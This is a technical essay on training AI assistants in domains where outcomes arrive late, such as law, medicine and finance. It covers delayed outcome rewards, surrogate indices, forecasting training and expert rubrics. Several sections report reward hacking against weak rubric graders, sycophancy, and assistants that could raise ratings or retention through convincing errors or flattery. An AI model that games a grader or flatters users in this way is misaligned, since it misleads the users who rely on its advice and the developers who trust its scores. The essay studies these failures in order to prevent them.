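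| Rater | Sees the outcome first | If latency is the obstacle | If expertise is the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson | No | Small or negative | Small or negative |
| Layperson | Yes | Large | Small or negative |
| Trained | No | Small or negative | Large |
| Trained | Yes | Large | Large |

The two middle rows distinguish the explanations. If both show a large lead, either an outcome or training alone is enough to produce one. The experiment would need a manageable number of people. If raters approve about 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, it would need about 330 ratings for each combination of domain, timing and correctness to have an 80% chance of detecting that the outcome changed the lead by 20 points more in law than in programming. That is roughly 2,600 ratings from laypeople and as many from trained raters. Detecting a 10-point difference would take four times as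 many.

The second stage would train two copies of the same assistant on the laypeople's ratings, with the same number of ratings and the same amount of training in each domain.

| Copy | Programming answers | Legal answers |
|---|---|---|
| Usual timing | Rated after the program runs | Rated before the ruling |
| Swapped timing | Rated before the program runs | Rated after the ruling |

If latency causes the gap, the first copy should gain more accuracy in programming and the second more in law. If both copies gain more in programming, something else about the domains causes it, such as the difficulty of the questions or what the model had already learned. The experiment should first use a separate reward model for each domain. Repeating it with a shared reward model would then measure how much carries over between them.

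## Using delayed outcomes as the reward

If early ratings reward convincing errors, a developer could wait and reward the assistant for what later happened to the user. This delayed-outcome signal can replace the first rating or be combined with it. Liang and colleagues got good results by simulating outcomes in a shop. Real outcomes don't depend on a simulator's accuracy, but they come late, and many never reach the developer.

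### Four kinds of signal

| Signal | What it measures | How late it comes | How an assistant could raise it without helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the user again | What the user says happened | Whenever the developer asks | Give advice that fails only after the survey |
| Later messages | Complaints, repeated requests, reported results | Usually minutes, sometimes months | End conversations before users complain |
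| Retention | Whether the user comes back | A day to several months | Flatter users, or leave problems half solved |
| Resolved forecasts | Whether a predicted event happened | Days to years | Find an answer that has leaked into the question |

Asking the user again later is the most direct option. An app could ask a tenant after three months whether the landlord had returned the deposit. This is better than asking for a second thumbs-up, which might only measure how helpful the advice had felt.

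Later messages take less effort to collect. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a model to classify user messages from more than a million ChatGPT conversations. Users retried a request with feedback in 26.5% of the messages and expressed satisfaction in 1.25%. The researchers also trained a small model to prefer answers rewritten in response to such feedback, which raised its average score on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8. But that feedback came from simulated users, who pointed out faulty steps in mathematics problems that people had already marked. To learn about slow outcomes, a developer would need messages such as "the court rejected it", but Sharma and colleagues found that few Claude users came back to report regret.

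Retention is easy to measure because every product records who returns. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) compares several reward models on the Chai chatbot platform over 30 days and reports that users left more slowly with a reward model than without one. *SAGE* (2026) uses next-day retention to select a chatbot's instructions. One run of its optimizer took about an hour, but the live test took about 48 hours, so waiting for results limited how quickly the optimizer could improve the instructions, even though the outcome was only a day away.

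People also return for reasons unrelated to good advice. A tenant may come back daily during a dispute, then have no more questions after winning it. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a company could game its own measure. If past tests show that people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, a team could raise the day-7 figure by sending a notification every seven days, without making anyone more likely to stay.

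### Failures that haven't surfaced yet

Whatever deadline a developer sets, some outcomes will come after it. Statisticians call such data censored. If the developer counts every answer without a known failure as a success, slow domains will look safer than they are, because more of their failures appear after the deadline.

| After three months | Slow domain | Fast domain |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that will fail | 20% | 10% |
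| Share of those failures that have surfaced | 30% | 95% |
| Failures the developer sees | 6% | 9.5% |

The slow domain looks better, although its answers fail twice as often. A developer can recover each domain's true failure rate by dividing the observed rate by the share of failures that have surfaced, but only if the developer knows that share. A developer who assumed a share of 50% for the slow domain would estimate a failure rate of 12% instead of the true 20%. If the assumed share were above 60%, the estimate would fall below the fast domain's true rate of 10%.

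A wrong ranking of domains could misdirect a developer's effort, but it wouldn't directly change which answers GRPO favors unless answers to the same prompt fail at different speeds. Suppose someone in debt could either take out a new loan, which turns out badly 20% of the time and usually after years, or negotiate with creditors, which fails 10% of the time and usually within weeks. After three months, most of the failed negotiations but few of the bad loans would have come to light. The loan would therefore look better, and the assistant would learn to recommend the option that fails more often but later.

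Online advertisers have a similar problem, since people may buy something up to a month after seeing an ad. Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) adds a model of the delay to the model of who will buy. To apply it to advice, let $p$ be the probability that an answer eventually fails, and suppose that failures surface at a constant rate $\lambda$. The probability of having seen no failure by time $t$ is then

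$$P(\text{no failure seen by } t) = (1-p) + p\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

The two terms are the shares of answers that will never fail and answers whose failure hasn't surfaced yet. In the slow domain these are 80% and 14%, so an answer with no known failure still has about a 15% chance of failing later. Fitting $p$ and $\lambda$ together lets a developer give less weight to the absence of a failure when it is too early to tell.

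Waiting longer gives more accurate labels, but the data get older. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes systems that avoid the wait by recording "no purchase" immediately, then adding a second, positive record if the person buys.

Advertisers usually see a purchase eventually, but developers never learn about some failures of advice, and they can't detect these by modeling the delay. If 20% of answers fail but users only ever report 30% of those failures, the records look the same as if 6% had failed and users had reported them all. To tell these cases apart, a developer would need outside information, perhaps from closely following a small random group of users.

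### How much delay slows learning

Even if every outcome eventually arrives, the assistant keeps answering questions while it waits. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) analyzes how delay affects regret, which is how much less reward an algorithm gets than the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Delay multiplies regret when rewards can change arbitrarily. If they come from a stable random process, it instead adds an amount that depends on how many decisions are awaiting feedback.

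The researchers' BOLD method, designed for rewards that change over time, helps explain why delay multiplies regret. It runs several copies of an ordinary learning algorithm and gives each decision to a copy that isn't waiting for feedback. Each copy learns as if there were no delay, but from only part of the data. Suppose the algorithm's regret after $n$ decisions would be $\sqrt{n}$ without delay, or 100 after 10,000 decisions. If feedback arrives 99 decisions late, BOLD needs 100 copies. Each copy makes 100 decisions and has a regret of 10, so the total regret is 1,000.

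Delay should therefore do less harm on questions whose right answers stay the same than on those that depend on changing laws or prices. But the theory assumes that feedback is accurate when it arrives. BOLD's guarantee also assumes that the delay does not depend on the decision. That is doubtful for advice, because a bad contract clause may go unnoticed for longer than a good one takes to prove useful.

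### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

A developer may be able to act sooner by using partial outcomes. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in *Impatient Bandits*, tried this with Spotify podcasts. They wanted to identify new shows that listeners would play on many of the 59 days after discovering them. Their model learned from data on 200 older shows how early listening predicts later listening. Each day, the algorithm updated its estimate for every new show, drew a plausible value from each estimate, and recommended the shows with the highest draws, which gave shows with uncertain estimates a chance of being recommended.

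In tests on recorded data, this worked better than waiting 60 days for full results. It also beat an algorithm that used only whether listeners returned the day after discovering a show. That algorithm did about as well for a month, then stopped improving because it had settled on inferior shows. Eight days of listening explained half of the variation between shows in total listening over 59 days, and a month explained 95%. But the first week's listening is part of that total, whereas a court ruling usually comes more than a week after the legal advice.

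Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements, called surrogates, into one prediction. From older records, they estimate

$$\mu(s, x) = E[\,Y \mid S = s,\, X = x\,]$$

which is the average late outcome $Y$ among people with early results $s$ and background $x$. They then compare the average prediction for people who received a new treatment with the average for people who didn't. The method requires a fair comparison between these groups, which randomization provides, and the same relationship between early and late results in both datasets. Its key assumption, surrogacy, is that the treatment $W$ provides no further information about the late outcome once the early results and background are known:

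$$W \perp Y \mid S, X$$

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training program in California. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside and predicted them using records from three other places. Employment, earnings and benefit data from the first six quarters gave an estimate close to the program's actual effect over nine years.

With an AI assistant, the treatment could be a new version and the surrogate a thumbs-up. Suppose that in older records, 80% of users who gave a thumbs-up later had a good outcome, compared with 50% of the others. If the new version raises the share of users who give a thumbs-up from 60% to 70%, the index predicts that good outcomes will rise from 68% to 71%. But if the additional thumbs-up ratings come from more convincing errors, good outcomes may have become rarer. Surrogacy therefore fails in the situation that the latency argument describes.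 A surrogate closer to the result, such as whether a landlord accepted a tenant's letter, would be safer.

Surrogates have a good record on online platforms, where the delayed outcome is usually a continuation of the early behavior. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 200 tests at Netflix. Conclusions from 14 days of data agreed with those from 63 days about 95% of the time, but the 14-day data identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that the later results would have justified launching. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of choosing which customers to target. Targeting by revenue in the first one to six months didn't detectably improve on the company's existing practice, but a surrogate index closely matched the effect on 18-month revenue.

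Sigerson and colleagues gathered 26 experts from online platforms and universities, who largely agreed that an effect rarely changes direction over time. One of their exceptions matters for AI assistants because it involves content quality. Facebook removed some quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

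Surrogates learned without an experiment are less reliable. People with more free time may use a service more in their first week and also stay longer, which would make early use look like a stronger cause of staying than it is. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) notes that a change can even raise early engagement while lowering later retention. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a correction for such hidden causes, but Sigerson and colleagues concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

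### Training on resolved forecasts

Forecasting offers the clearest evidence that language models can learn from delayed outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) places it in a "gray zone of verifiability" because nobody can check a forecast until the outcome is known. A common reward is based on the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

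Researchers rarely wait for the events to happen. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) write in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* that waiting is too slow for training, so they used old news that the model hadn't seen. The outcomes were already known, but the model still had to predict them. The main danger is leakage. More than 40% of the questions their system had selected contained the answer, and training without removing such leaks made the model worse at forecasting.

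*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, along with 100,000 generated questions. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on questions generated from news and tested it on human-written ones. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to search for its own evidence. All three papers report calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

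| Study | Training questions | Calibration error before training | After training | Brier score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 110,000 | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.190 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 5,120 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.179 |
| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 | 0.185 | 0.128 | 0.254 |

The Brier scores aren't comparable between rows because the questions differ. The 2025 model beat OpenAI's o1, which scored 0.202, but not the betting market, which scored 0.151. Afifi and colleagues emphasize that their small model narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.5, a much more expensive model that Anthropic has since surpassed, but both did worse than always answering 50% would have. The questions were hard because the researchers kept only those on which the market was undecided, though the market still scored 0.189. Training on outcomes clearly improved how well the models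 judged their own uncertainty, but the evidence that it made them good forecasters is more mixed.

The gains in calibration may carry over to advice. Chandak and colleagues found that their model also became better calibrated on general tests of factual knowledge and scientific reasoning, which involved no forecasts. An assistant trained this way might hedge more appropriately on legal questions even if nobody ever measured a legal outcome.

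Small choices in the reward can remove the incentive to forecast honestly. Suppose an event has a 5% chance, and the model samples two forecasts, 5% and 0%. The 0% forecast scores better 19 times out of 20, but only by 0.0025. When the event happens, it scores worse by 0.0975, so the 5% forecast scores better on average. Standard GRPO rescales these differences to the same size, which gives the 0% forecast a much better average score. In the 2025 experiments, 39.3% of the forecasts from a model trained with standard GRPO were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the rescaling.

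Chandak and colleagues found other side effects. Rewarding accuracy alone produced badly calibrated answers, and rewarding only a version of the Brier score led the model to answer "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding the two rewards together cut the "Unknown" answers to about 4%.

The events in these studies also tend to resolve soon. Afifi and colleagues set the forecast date 7 to 90 days before the result, and *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes generated questions that resolve within 3 to 7 days. Training on outcomes can therefore reintroduce a milder form of the original bias, in which outcomes that take a month are well represented but those that take ten years are missing.

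### From forecasts to advice

A forecast usually doesn't affect the event, so one election result can score eight different forecasts. But advice changes what the user does. If an assistant writes eight answers for a tenant, the tenant can follow only one, and nobody learns how the other seven would have turned out. GRPO therefore can't compare these answers to the same prompt using real outcomes alone.

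Developers could instead compare different users, but people who follow bold advice may already differ from those who follow cautious advice. Randomly assigning users to one of two versions removes this confounding but takes a lot of data, because most of what happens to a tenant depends on the landlord, the lease and other people's advice. Detecting a fall in bad outcomes from 20% to 18% would take about 6,000 known outcomes for each version. Even then, the result wouldn't show which sentence of an answer had helped.

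A model trained on past outcomes could also judge answers that nobody has tried. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains a model to predict which of two research ideas will do better. Reinforcement learning alone led to reward hacking and incomplete reasoning, so training had to begin with fine-tuning on examples of reasoning. Such a model would still have the same weakness as any simulator if its errors favored particular answers.

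Missing follow-ups are a separate problem from delay. Suppose a developer surveys 1,000 users, 200 of whom received advice that failed. If 5% of those users reply and 15% of the others do, the survey shows a failure rate of 8% instead of the true 20%. With the response rates swapped, it shows 43%. Waiting longer doesn't correct either figure. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar difficulty with clicks, copies and skips, where silence doesn't prove dissatisfaction and some answers attract more reactions than others. Its method sorts examples into hidden groups to correct for this. For surveys, a developer could pay a small random sample of users to reply and use their answers to check the rest.

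Following up with users also requires storing a link between each person and their conversation for months. Measuring outcomes reliably in medicine or finance might require health records or bank data, and even a follow-up question about a divorce could harm the user if someone else saw it on a shared computer. Asking for consent is the obvious safeguard, but people who agree may differ from those who refuse, which makes it harder to correct for the missing data.

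By the time an outcome arrives, the developer may also have replaced the model. Meta's character system went through 15 versions in about 16 months, so a result that took six months would come from a model five or six versions old. It could still help train a reward model, because a harmful lease clause is harmful whichever version recommended it. But a newer assistant may make errors that the old records don't contain. Sigerson and colleagues describe the same difficulty in long experiments, where engineers keep changing the product, so the final result reflects a series of versions.

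### OpenAI's promise to measure the long term

In April 2025, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In August, its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that OpenAI had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. OpenAI also said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly.

Neither statement explains how OpenAI measures satisfaction or usefulness, how long after an answer it does so, or whether it uses the measurements as a training reward or only to help decide what to release. Searches found no later publication that answers these questions or compares ChatGPT's accuracy before and after the change.

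The August post also says that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Fewer return visits could be a sign of this too, since someone who has understood their lab results may not need to ask again. OpenAI could check by asking random samples of people who came back and people who didn't whether ChatGPT had solved their problem. It could publish the answers separately for subjects such as programming, health and law.

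## Expert labels in place of user ratings

A tenant may wait months to learn whether an assistant's advice about a notice to leave was sound, but a housing lawyer could often judge it in minutes. The lawyer's label helps make up for the tenant's lack of expertise, but it is still a prediction of what a tribunal would decide, so it is useful only to the extent that lawyers predict those decisions accurately.

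Even a mediocre prediction may be better than a misleading rating. Suppose an expert judges both right and wrong answers correctly with probability $q$. The right answer's lead is then

$$J = q - (1 - q) = 2q - 1$$

An expert who is correct 75% of the time gives the right answer a 50-point lead, and one who is correct 55% of the time gives it a 10-point lead. In the worked example with a check rate of 0.1, users put the right answer 9 points behind. Any expert who is correct more than half the time would therefore at least push training in the right direction. Experts who are correct half the time add only noise, and experts who share a false belief push training in the wrong direction.

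### When experts predict well

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when people should trust a professional's intuition. Klein had spent much of his career studying its successes and Kahneman its failures, but they agreed on two conditions. The situation must offer valid cues, meaning signs that reliably predict what happens next. The professional must also have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback.

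Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, and some of the cues they used weren't yet in the medical literature. Long-term political forecasting doesn't meet the first condition. In Philip Tetlock's study, which lasted about fifteen years, experts predicted political events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

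The second condition is a problem in slow-verifiable domains, because latency also limits what experts can learn from their own practice. Kahneman and Klein write that finance professionals and psychotherapists may get ample feedback on short-term judgments, but that feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". This tends to make them overconfident, so a developer can't identify reliable labels by asking experts how confident they are.

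Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau of which professions develop real skill. Sorted by the slow domains discussed here, some of the results are:

| Domain | Judged well | Judged poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Accountants, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers |
| Medicine | Physicians and nurses on some tasks | Physicians and nurses on other tasks |
| Law | None listed | Court judges |
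| Personal problems | None listed | Clinical psychologists, psychiatrists |

Skill also varies across tasks within a profession. A financial analyst may be good at predicting whether a firm will succeed commercially but not at telling whether its shares are underpriced. The analyst's labels could be valuable for the first question and worthless for the second.

These findings are about intuition, but an expert who labels answers can also look things up. A physician who consults a treatment guideline draws on the outcomes of far more patients than any one doctor sees. Expert labels should be most useful where a written rule settles the question or researchers have already collected outcomes, and least useful for predicting how a single stock will perform or whether a marriage will last. Where the cues are weak but good records exist, a statistical model may predict better than the expert.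 Kahneman and Klein cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas were more accurate than professionals in 63 studies, about as accurate in 65 and less accurate in 8.

### Turning judgments into rewards

The simplest way to use experts is to have them choose between pairs of answers, as other annotators do. These choices don't include the reason a lawyer preferred one answer, so the reward model may learn to score answers on length or tone instead.

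A rubric makes the reasons explicit. It lists criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt, each with a weight, and another language model, the grader, decides which ones an answer meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute the reward as

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Take the patient who asked whether lung surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. A physician might give 10 points for saying that it wouldn't, 6 for naming a collapsed lung as the usual cause, and 2 for clear writing. A clumsy but correct answer would score 0.89, and a clear answer that got both facts wrong would score 0.11.

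Experts could also correct lay ratings. A developer could have lawyers grade a random sample of the answers that users have rated, then train a model to predict where the lawyers would disagree with the users. The correction has to vary by answer, because subtracting the same amount from every legal answer's rating would change nothing under GRPO.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a large-scale example of rubrics. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations about health, with a median of 11 per conversation. The physicians came from 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades responses against the criteria.

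To check the grader, physicians gave 60,896 yes-or-no verdicts on whether particular answers met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and the grader. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 out of 1 on macro-F1, which averages how accurately a grader identifies met and unmet criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI Overviews, repeated the check on 3,000 of the cases and got 0.707.

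The grader can therefore stand in for a physician about as well as another physician could. But these figures measure only agreement with medical opinion. Language models generated most of the conversations, so there was usually no patient whose later health could show who was right.

### Training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others.

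| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Reward: grader's overall score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Reward: the same, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Reward: rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Reward: rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Reward: rubrics written by a model from reference answers | 35.9% |

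In a separate experiment with 20,000 medical prompts, training with rubrics improved the HealthBench score by up to 31% relative to training on the grader's overall scores.

Models can evidently write rubrics about as useful as physicians' rubrics, but they write better ones with a good answer to work from. Developers may therefore need experts' answers more than a full set of expert-written criteria. The gains may be somewhat inflated because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the main tests. Rubric training in science raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test by 7% relative to training on overall scores. This is better evidence of real improvement because the test's answers are known. None of the experiments included user ratings, so they don't show how much better rubrics would be than thumbs-up ratings.

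In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) worked with legal experts to define good legal answers by their style, their coverage of the relevant facts and statutes, and their chain of reasoning. They scored answers in Chinese on each of these qualities and trained reward models on preference pairs made from the scores. Training an assistant with each reward model improved the quality that model measured. The need for specialist reward models is less clear. On five tasks that tested coverage, answers from a pool of five models scored 49.6 on average. Choosing among them with the legal reward model raised the score to 66.3, but a general-purpose reward model raised it to 68.0.

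Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), a team at the investment company Vanguard, tried to use very little expert time in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. Experts graded about 100 rewritten search queries and explained their grades. The researchers distilled the explanations into four criteria and combined the score on those criteria with an automatic check of whether the search had found an answer. A model trained on this combined reward found relevant passages up to 6% more often than one trained on a simple pass-or-fail reward.

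Part of the advantage came from partial credit. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score. The combined reward gave different scores within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for the pass-or-fail reward. But the training and test questions covered general knowledge, so the result supports the method but doesn't show that it improves financial advice.

### Choosing whom to ask

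Calling someone an expert hides how much reliability varies from question to question. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, model this by adding a reliability term $\beta$ to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

The value of $\beta$ depends on both the rater and the pair. If answer A is truly one point better, a rater with a $\beta$ of 3 chooses it 95% of the time, while one with a $\beta$ of 0.1 chooses it about 52% of the time. The expertise problem is to decide which comparisons to send to which raters without knowing their $\beta$.

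Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested this on two simple control tasks with four simulated teachers, each reliable on different comparisons. Always asking the most reliable teacher raised the average final reward from 259 to 890 for making a simulated figure walk and from 396 to 756 for balancing a pole on a cart, although the pole-balancing results varied widely between runs. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) similarly found that an algorithm received more reward when it could choose its teacher than when it got one at random.

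In practice, developers don't know $\beta$. Credentials are a rough substitute. A track record would be better, but building one requires outcomes, and when those arrive late, it is hard to identify the best experts in the domains where they are most needed. Some questions also fall between specialties. For example, the tax consequences of a divorce may be outside the competence of both a tax adviser and a family lawyer.

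The model may also underestimate the value of expert labels. In the simulations, a teacher with no expertise chooses at random, but real lay raters may consistently favor the wrong answer. Replacing them with experts would then remove bias as well as noise.

### How much experts disagree

Experts often disagree about the same answer. In *PRBench* (2025), Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues had 182 professionals write 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks in law and finance. A second expert agreed that 93.9% of the criteria were valid, but experts agreed much less on whether an answer met them. Two tests of AI-written financial reports, *FinResearchBench II* (2026) and *ICBCBench* (2026), give similar figures. Some of these figures use Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

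| Test | Expert with expert | Model with expert |
|---|---|---|
| PRBench | kappa 0.589 | kappa 0.605 (GPT-4.1) |
| FinResearchBench II | kappa 0.622 | kappa 0.694 |
| ICBCBench | 71% of comparisons | 73% of comparisons |

Concrete criteria help graders agree. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) reports excellent agreement among lawyers who checked answers for specific legal issues. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), giving a model the rubric raised the correlation between its grades and an expert's from 0.204 to 0.627.

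Borgohain and Mariathas studied why physicians disagreed on 22.5% of verdicts in HealthBench. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of verdicts when the question left out information or was unclear. When the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%, almost the same as when nothing was uncertain (13.2%). Developers could therefore reduce some disagreement by giving experts more context, though missing or unclear information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

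A majority vote reduces random errors. If three experts are each correct 75% of the time and err independently, their majority is correct 84% of the time. But a majority vote can't fix an error that the whole profession shares, and experts who all lacked feedback on the same long-term outcomes may well share such errors.

### What expert time costs

Writing good criteria takes a lot of time. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical test, has 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each, and each case took Zheng and colleagues 8 to 16 physician-hours to write. That comes to nearly 30,000 hours before review, and the project cost roughly 1.6 million yuan. At the same rate, covering the 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model would take about 390,000 hours, or nearly 200 years of full-time work, though somewhat less if the prompts already existed.

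Applying finished criteria is much cheaper. In *LexRubric* (2026), legal experts scored answers for about $1.50 each, and a model doing the same job agreed with them 79% of the time. Together with the results from Gunjal and colleagues and from Vanguard, this suggests that a small amount of expert work can achieve a lot if models do the rest. However, the assistant then learns from the experts only through a grader, which can introduce errors.

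### Gaming the rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how an assistant learns to exploit those mistakes. They trained a model with rubrics on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one. At regular intervals, they had three frontier models check the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met.

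During training, the share of new medical credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader and stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. The most common error, about a third of the total, was giving credit when an answer met only one part of a criterion that required several. Gunjal and colleagues had used the same weak grader for their rewards. The assistant trained with the weak grader improved on HealthBench for 200 steps, then lost a quarter of its gains.

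Like users, the grader can reward plausible answers, giving the assistant credit for text that resembles what the criterion asks for. A better grader reduces the problem, but it can't penalize faults that the rubric leaves out. Even when the assistant was trained with the stronger grader, frontier models preferred it to the original only when they judged with the rubric. Without a rubric, they preferred the original. The trained assistant's answers were more complete but less factually correct and less concise. Because these judges were also AI models, confirmation by physicians would strengthen the result.

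Rubrics may encourage assistants to include too much, because it is easier to list what an answer should include than everything it should avoid. When Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of the study's cases, other physicians found that the answers met only 34% of the criteria. Some answers may have been poor, but busy doctors also leave out much that a rubric would reward. An assistant that learns to mention everything will score well, but a patient may have trouble finding the most important instruction.

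### Whether experts favor polished answers

Experts are less likely than laypeople to miss a factual error, but they may still reward good presentation. Physicians in Shekar and colleagues' study of medical answers rated AI answers lower when they knew the source, so their ratings can depend on more than content. Direct evidence that polish misleads experts is lacking. A fair test would give specialists right and wrong answers, each in plain and polished versions.

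The evidence is better that training on expert criteria can favor polish. In *Autorubric* (2026), a model trained on experts' criteria for following instructions improved most on style, phrasing and format, but still failed some factual criteria. Cai and colleagues reward legal style by measuring how closely an answer's vocabulary, sentence lengths and word combinations match those of real Chinese court documents. Lawyers may value this style, but an answer can match it perfectly and still cite the wrong statute. Rewarding it could therefore make such errors more convincing to laypeople.

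Developers can keep separate scores for style and accuracy, as Cai and colleagues do, and give accuracy more weight. They can also adjust scores for length. Because length can influence automated grading, *InclusionMed* (2026) uses a length-adjusted score for HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases from clinicians' own work.

### The user's situation and values

Like other annotators, experts see only the transcript. A lawyer may approve advice to challenge an eviction notice without knowing that the tenant has already found a better apartment. The tenant could have rejected that advice immediately, so replacing user ratings entirely would discard information that only users have.

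Expert labels also contain value judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models classify the wording of HealthBench's shared criteria, and about 70% concerned what an answer ought to do rather than facts or procedures. The models differed on the exact share, but physicians were clearly judging more than medical accuracy. A physician might mark down an answer that helps a patient consider stopping a treatment, even if the patient cares more about feeling well than about living longer.

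Rubrics can account for some of this. The general criteria that Zheng and colleagues gave their physicians include asking for missing information, respecting the user's ability to decide, and considering the user's risk tolerance and past experience. A grader can check whether an answer includes questions about these things, but not whether the final advice suited the user. Developers could instead ask experts how likely each outcome is and ask users which outcome they want, but they would then need to combine both kinds of reward.

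### Critiques written by models

An expert with ten minutes to judge a long answer may miss an error even in a familiar field. A model could first write a critique that points to a specific passage and explains what may be wrong with it. The expert would then only have to check that claim, which is usually easier than searching the whole answer. For example, a lawyer who reads that a cited statute doesn't apply to commercial leases can look up that one point.

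The critique may be plausible but wrong. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes a small experiment in which experts reviewed cases where they and a model disagreed about a report's relevance. After seeing the model's reasoning, they could keep their verdict or switch to the model's. Experts switched more often when the topic was only close to their field than when it was their exact specialty. They may have been right to switch, since the explanations sometimes cleared up details they hadn't understood, but the experiment didn't establish whose verdict was correct.

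Critiques may have the most influence on the experts least able to check them. To find out whether critiques help, researchers could give specialists answers with known errors and show half of the specialists critiques, including some that object to correct passages. Critiques would be worth using if the specialists who saw them found more of the errors without rejecting many correct passages. Running the test separately with specialists in the exact field and in neighboring fields would show how closely a developer has to match experts to questions.

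## Weighting rewards by domain

A developer who has both user ratings and expert labels must decide how much each should count, and the best balance may differ between programming and law. A domain weight is a number that sets this balance for prompts in one domain. Developers can use it in two ways, which have different effects. They can scale a reward, for example by multiplying every user rating of a legal answer by 0.1, or mix it with a reward from another source.

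### Scaling and mixing

In the worked example with a check rate of 0.1, users rate the right answer 9 points below the confident wrong one. Multiplying their ratings by 0.1 reduces the gap to 0.9 points, so the assistant may learn more slowly, but it still learns to prefer the wrong answer.

Mixing can reverse the order. Suppose experts approve the right answer 85% of the time and the wrong one 35% of the time, a lead of 50 points. If user ratings have weight $w$ and expert labels have weight $1-w$, the right answer's lead is

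$$-0.09\,w + 0.50\,(1-w) = 0.50 - 0.59\,w$$

which is positive when $w$ is below about 0.85. The table compares this with a fast domain, where the check rate is 0.9 and the experts are equally good.

| Weight on users | Right answer's lead, slow domain | Right answer's lead, fast domain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.09 | +0.79 |
| 0.9 | −0.03 | +0.76 |
| 0.6 | +0.15 | +0.67 |
| 0.2 | +0.38 | +0.56 |
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.50 |

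Expert ratings improve the signal in the slow domain but weaken it in the fast one, where most users have already tried the answer. Expert and user ratings have the same lead at a check rate of about 0.64. Using a single weight for both domains therefore loses some signal in at least one, which is the main argument for setting weights by domain.

The threshold would drop from 0.85 to 0.36 if the experts' lead fell to 5 points. Similarly, OpenAI believed that a weakened primary reward had contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy.

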